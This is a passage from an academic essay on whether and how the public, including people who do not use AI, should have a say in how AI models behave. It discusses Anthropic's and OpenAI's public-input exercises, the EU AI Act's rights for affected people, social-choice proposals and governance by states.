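Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes giving more people a more direct part in decisions about AI. He argues, among other things, that because software and data cross borders so easily, the society that lives under AI is the whole world. No existing democracy has a worldwide constituency, and any smaller one seems to leave out people who live under the same technology.

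The table weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A company can give its model a different default tone in each country, so the people of each country could choose their own. But Australians can't protect themselves by choosing limits only for agents that run in Australia, because agents that run elsewhere can also reach them. Gabriel warned in 2020 that advanced AI might be a global technology that nobody could divide into a separate version for each society, and an American company's agents have since reached both an Australian government portal and a German wiki.

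Himmelreich also argues that broader participation duplicates existing governance and uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. The Australian inquiry gives this some support, since an elected committee questioned OpenAI in public without a worldwide vote. But the hearing came only after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, and the owners of an old wiki can't expect a senior executive to fly in and answer their questions, as a national government can.

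In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early. That seems the right response to the problem of scale, because a company can give a hearing to someone whose files its agent has copied even if a world electorate is unworkable.

### Whether a random sample can stand in for everyone

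If a constituency is too large to meet, one could choose some of its members at random. The size of the constituency is no obstacle to this. For a sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* support a proposal, the usual 95% margin of error is:

- Margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 60% of a sample of 1,000 support a proposal, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the sample comes from a large city or from eight billion people. A group of 1,000 can also spend several days on a question, which the whole world can't.

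A random sample is much worse at including people with rare but serious stakes. Suppose one person in 10,000 runs a website that agents could damage. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including any of them. The organisers could reserve seats for website owners, but they would first have to decide whose stakes are large enough, which is the same problem that made weighted voting difficult.

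People can also decline to take part. If half the world supports a proposal, and 20% of supporters but only 10% of opponents accept an invitation, two-thirds of the participants will be supporters. Inviting more people doesn't correct this. Organisers can balance the sample by age, sex or country, but that helps only if those characteristics explain why people declined.

Even a perfectly representative sample shows what people in general think, and a company may have more need of other information. A thousand strangers can advise it on how a model should talk about private individuals, but they can't tell it that the model has said something false about a particular teacher. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* values inclusive discussion partly because it brings new considerations to light. The people who could raise those considerations are often the few whom the model has already harmed.

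A more fundamental objection is that the people in a sample have no authority to decide for everyone else. If organisers draw 1,000 people from eight billion, each person has a one in eight million chance of a place. The rest didn't choose the members and can't instruct or remove them. Even if the members closely resemble the population, that doesn't give them authority over it, just as agreeing with a woman about everything doesn't give her twin the right to sign a contract for her.

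A defender of selection by lottery can point to juries, which have the authority to convict defendants who didn't choose them. An equal lottery also respects people's equal status, because everyone has the same chance of a place. These are good replies where a legislature has set up the lottery, because the jurors' authority comes from a law that citizens can change. But no legislature represents the whole world, and an AI company can't give a global sample a public mandate that the company itself lacks. States could authorise a sample by treaty, though this would leave out people whose governments don't represent them.

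The objection has less force if the sample only gives advice. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal 2025) argues, as Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen do, that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy. Advice from a sample may be enough for better decisions but not for self-government, because almost everyone still lives with a choice they had no part in. If everyone a decision seriously affects has a right to be heard, as Lagerspetz suggests, a company can't satisfy the teacher's right by listening to someone else.

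## Who has been consulted about AI values, and with what power

AI companies can mean different things by "democratising AI". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish making AI easier to use, letting more people help build it, spreading its profits, and letting people share in decisions about how others develop and use it. Only sharing in decisions gives people a say, and it can conflict with making AI easier to use. For example, the public might decide to restrict an AI drug-discovery tool to a few people because it could also find new poisons.

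In several exercises, members of the public have said how models should behave, usually about 1,000 people at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, ran in 2023. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study by OpenAI researchers. The last row of the table is a contrasting case, in which volunteers built a language model called BLOOM themselves.

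| Exercise | Who could take part? | How did people come to take part? | What did they decide? | Did this bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | US adults who had read about or discussed generative AI | A survey company found 1,002 people who matched the population by age, gender, income and region | Which principles for a chatbot had broad support | No. Anthropic trained an experimental model on them |
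| OpenAI, 2025 | People who could read English | OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Which of four answers to a prompt they preferred | No. OpenAI's internal review decided what to change |
| OpenAI, 2026 | People from the 2025 survey, and newcomers | 685 people returned and 297 joined from 31 countries | Which of three answers to a prompt they preferred | No. OpenAI released the data for research |
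| BLOOM | AI developers | More than 1,000 volunteered | How to build a model that works in 46 languages | Yes, because they were the developer |

CIP has since run its own international surveys, the Global Dialogues, with roughly 1,000 people from about 70 countries in each round. Their reach brings them closer to the all-affected principle than a survey in one country, but developers are free to ignore the results. The BLOOM volunteers had real control, but they had it because they could do the work, which is not grounds for a say under either principle.

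### What 1,002 Americans changed

Participants in the 2023 exercise used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. To protect the smaller group, Huang and colleagues gave each statement *s* a score:

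- Score(*s*) = share of group A that agrees with *s* × share of group B that agrees with *s*

They then took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. A statement accepted by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would score 0.70 and miss the list, although 89% of all voters agreed with it, while a statement accepted by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and get in.

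The rule therefore trades a little overall support for agreement across groups. But it protects only groups large enough to be detected in the votes. A handful of people whom a model could seriously harm would not form a group of their own, so their objections would barely affect the score.

The organisers also had considerable power. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, basing seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. They excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report it. That was reasonable in 2023, but an agent with an email account could now make such a report, and the rule would matter a great deal to the people it reported and the people it protected. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, though the choice of values matters most when principles conflict.

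To measure the effect of the public's principles, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well in language and maths, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters also scored them slightly differently on harm, but the paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

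So public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it did not make the model's political opinions more like the public's. On survey questions, the publicly trained model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their rules would not necessarily give their opinions.

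Anthropic was free to ignore the exercise, and it kept its own constitution for its products. However, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the participants as US citizens, but Huang and colleagues recruited US adults. The difference matters because resident non-citizens, who cannot vote for president, could take part. Neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle explains why participation should be limited to the United States. Anthropic does not govern Americans, and its models affect people elsewhere. A sample of US adults would better suit a decision by the American government.

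The screening questions also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, even if their bank was using it to assess their loan application. Non-users who followed the news could still take part. Huang and colleagues added the questions because an earlier trial without them had produced poor data. They did not expect much bias, since 58% of American adults had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But if the other 42% had all failed the screening, the study would have excluded many of the people least able to protect themselves from a technology they didn't know about.

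### Eighty per cent agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 survey measured how often participants agreed with its Model Spec, without showing them the Spec. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model's rankings might have matched people's fairly often even if the Spec had been worse. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it did not ask participants whether they supported the changes it drew from their answers.

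The choice of answers that participants compare can also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduces a collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, argues that the answers offered in such studies are usually too alike to reveal the main differences in people's values. If every answer is neutral, participants who want the model to take a side cannot show it. OpenAI partly addressed this by generating three of its four answers to represent different opinions.

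People disagreed with OpenAI's Model Spec mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, lists OpenAI's responses to some of these disagreements. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to be allowed to tailor such content to particular people, but OpenAI refused. It put off a decision on allowing erotica for consenting adults.

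There is a good argument for the refusal. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, and nobody asked them to consider the effects of a campaign sending a million personalised messages. Recipients would be affected without having used the model. OpenAI's veto may therefore have protected outsiders from the preferences of the people it consulted, but OpenAI alone decided when outsiders needed that protection.

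OpenAI's handling of erotica is harder to defend. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the feature in October 2025, two months after the company had put the question off. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that OpenAI then backed away from it, after having trouble removing references to incest and bestiality during testing, and as it turned towards business customers. OpenAI changed its position twice while the survey result stayed the same.

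OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Neither users nor business customers can override the highest rules, many of which protect other people. The public therefore has the least influence over the part of the Spec that matters most to non-users.

In the 2026 study, Hitzig and colleagues worked with about 15,000 criteria for good answers, most of which participants in the earlier survey had written or rated. People preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's overall ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order, so they are more useful for describing a group than for knowing what any one person wants. OpenAI released them as a research tool and stresses that they represent the participants'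 views, not its own.

For some prompts, participants looked after the interests of people who were absent. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. Women applying to him for a job could have asked for little more. Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. According to the summary of their views, participants wanted a neutral tone, evidence and some mention of gender equality. Those requests are sensible, but very few women in rural Senegal could have met the requirement that participants read English, and they might have raised something no one else considered.

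OpenAI's recruitment comes closer to the all-affected principle than Anthropic's did because it reached many countries. But OpenAI says it aims to reflect the values of "all the people we serve", which most naturally means its users. Its participants varied in how much they used AI, so some may have been non-users. Neither OpenAI's exercise nor the 2023 one recruited anyone because a model had affected them. Organisers could seek out affected non-users by inviting people who had complained about a model's false statement, or owners of websites that AI agents had entered.

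### What a model owes to people who are not its users

Developers also write rules to protect outsiders without consulting them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should act on from everyone else. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the others too, for example by being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. If the landlord in the earlier example used Claude to write to his tenant, she could expect Claude to be honest with her but not to argue on her behalf.

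Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether the people who would bear a risk have consented to it. The risk of a dangerous diet would therefore count for less if a user planned the diet for himself than if he planned it for his unsuspecting flatmate.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules against hateful content about protected groups and against helping to manipulate people's political views through targeted messages. It also instructs models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. This rule should cover a parent's request to find out whether a teacher has a history of depression.

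Rules like these may do more for non-users than a survey does, because they apply every time someone asks the model for something. But while they take non-users' interests into account, they don't give non-users a say. The teacher can't enforce the privacy rule, and the company can rewrite it without asking him. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the Spec as an evolving document that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. This is valuable because critics can hold a company to a published rule much more easily than to a secret one. OpenAI also claims there that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which is a strong claim given that OpenAI may overrule the surveys.

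### Rights for affected people in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives some affected people enforceable claims. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people for loans, sorting job applications and deciding who receives public benefits. If an organisation uses such a system to make a decision with serious consequences for someone, and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the organisation to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

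This right suits non-users well because anyone who is judged has it, customer or not. In Bauböck's scheme, it resembles the protection and the chance to contest decisions that people get by being subject to a government. It also covers some private decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

The Act also requires public bodies, and some private ones such as banks assessing borrowers, to carry out an impact assessment before they first use one of these systems. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the ways it could harm them. This makes the central question of the all-affected principle, who is affected, a routine part of compliance. But they don't have to consult those groups, although the Act's preamble suggests that they could.

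Neither provision is much use yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation covers the same listed uses, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027 either.

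The Act protects affected people in the EU whatever their citizenship, so a Canadian living in Berlin will have its protections even though she can't vote for the European Parliament, which helped pass it. A woman in Lagos seems less protected if an EU country uses AI to assess her visa application, since she is outside the EU when the decision affects her.

These are also rights against the organisation that uses a system. An applicant who learns that a model counted a gap in her career against her can challenge the employer, but she gets no say in how the developer trained the model.

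### Collective control at every stage

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that consulting people about a model's principles comes too late to give them much control. By then, the developer has decided whether to build the system, what data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to use and what to train it for. Afterwards, someone decides whether the model is good enough to release and which sources it can use when it answers. They propose letting people influence each of these decisions through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

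When groups must agree on a number, taking the median of their proposals removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, which was a serious problem for letting people report their own stakes. Suppose five groups must set the largest acceptable gap between the error rates for men and women in a system that sorts job applications, and they propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 percentage points. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 50, the average rises from 3.8 to 12.2, but the median stays at 3. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly each group feels, so it doesn't help a group with far more at stake than the others.

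Choosing a constitution is like electing a committee, with principles as the candidates. If 60% of people support one set of ten principles and 40% support another, choosing the ten most popular principles selects only the majority's set. A proportional rule would choose six from the first set and four from the second. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the 2023 exercise did not formally guarantee proportionality. But its scoring rule favoured principles that both groups could accept, an advantage that proportional rules lack. Committee members can argue and compromise, but a model given six principles from one side and four from the other may be left with contradictions.

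They also offer a way to test whether a finished system responds to people. They treat it as a function:

- *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

*X* is what the user asks, each *P* is one stakeholder's stated preferences, and *Y* is the answer. Several standard requirements for voting rules then become tests of an AI system:

- Participation: nobody should get a worse answer by stating her preferences than by keeping quiet. A shopping assistant would fail if it used a customer's stated wishes to steer her towards dearer goods.
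- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one available answer to another, the system should not give the other.
- Fairness over time: the system should not disregard the same people again and again.

A system will rarely pass such tests every time, so researchers would count how often it fails. A simple check is to compare its answer with the one it gives when it ignores everybody's preferences. If everyone prefers the answer that ignored their preferences, the consultation has made things worse.

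A fourth requirement, anonymity, is that every voter counts equally. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that it is appropriate here, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others. They also note that a system that ignored everyone would satisfy it.

They adopt the all-affected principle more or less by definition, since the voters are "stakeholders", meaning everyone the system affects. This will often include the general public, and organisations or regulators may speak for people who lack the expertise. Each group's votes could have a different weight at each stage. They want these weights decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers, because developers might otherwise use technical arguments to override the public.

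This brings back Whelan's regress, since somebody must choose the council. Bachmann and colleagues admit that they haven't specified who the stakeholders are or how to find them. In one of their own examples, a chatbot that helps pupils choose a university course has ten stakeholders: the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight universities or colleges, each of which wants to promote itself. The pupils are not among the ten and appear only as users who type questions. If each stakeholder had equal weight, a correctly applied proportional rule would still give the institutions influence over 80% of the decisions.

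The proposal also leaves the developer in charge. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the developer from the stakeholders because it ultimately decides what the system will do. Their tests could expose a developer that asked for people's preferences and then ignored them, but someone else would have to make it act on those preferences.

### Leaving it to states

A legislature can compel a company by banning a use of AI, requiring a hearing or punishing the company for breaking its own published rules, and voters can remove the legislators. A state can also claim that the public authorised it, which a company can't do on the basis of any survey. This approach fits well with Himmelreich's preference for making existing government more democratic and with Erman and Furendal's argument that companies lack a public mandate.

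Taiwan's government has used the same methods as the companies, with more effect. Its digital ministry had worked with CIP on "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about AI. In 2024 the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 of the people who volunteered to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that use AI-generated likenesses of famous people. The assembly was only advisory, but the government it advised could change the law for every platform in the country, and the legislature passed a law against such fraud that summer. These advertisements can deceive people who have never used an AI model, and texting random numbers can reach those people as easily as it reaches programmers.

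The main objection is that a state listens mostly to its own citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the United States, with about 4% of the world's population, has the most direct power over how they train their models. If Congress let developers accept a higher risk of their agents breaking into foreign computers, the owners of those computers would be in the position of the woman downstream, and American voters in that of the town.

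Other states can protect their own people to some extent. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign companies that offer systems there, and most of them would rather comply than lose the customers. A small or poor country has much less bargaining power, because a company loses very little by withdrawing its product. Withdrawal also wouldn't keep out agents that run elsewhere. Public control through states therefore tends to give the most influence to people in large, rich countries, and the least to people whose governments are weak or don't represent them.

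A defender of the all-subjected principle can accept part of this, because American law on training AI doesn't bind a Kenyan in Nairobi. Under that principle, the Kenyan would have no more claim to vote on the law than the Danes had to vote on the upkeep of Sweden's nuclear plants. The all-affected principle gives her a claim, but it need not be to a vote in American elections. Congress could require developers to investigate complaints from anyone their models harm, in any country, and to publish what they did about them, and it could let a regulator fine developers that fail to do so. That would give her a hearing backed by the threat of a fine, which is more than any of the company consultations has offered, though American voters could still take it away.
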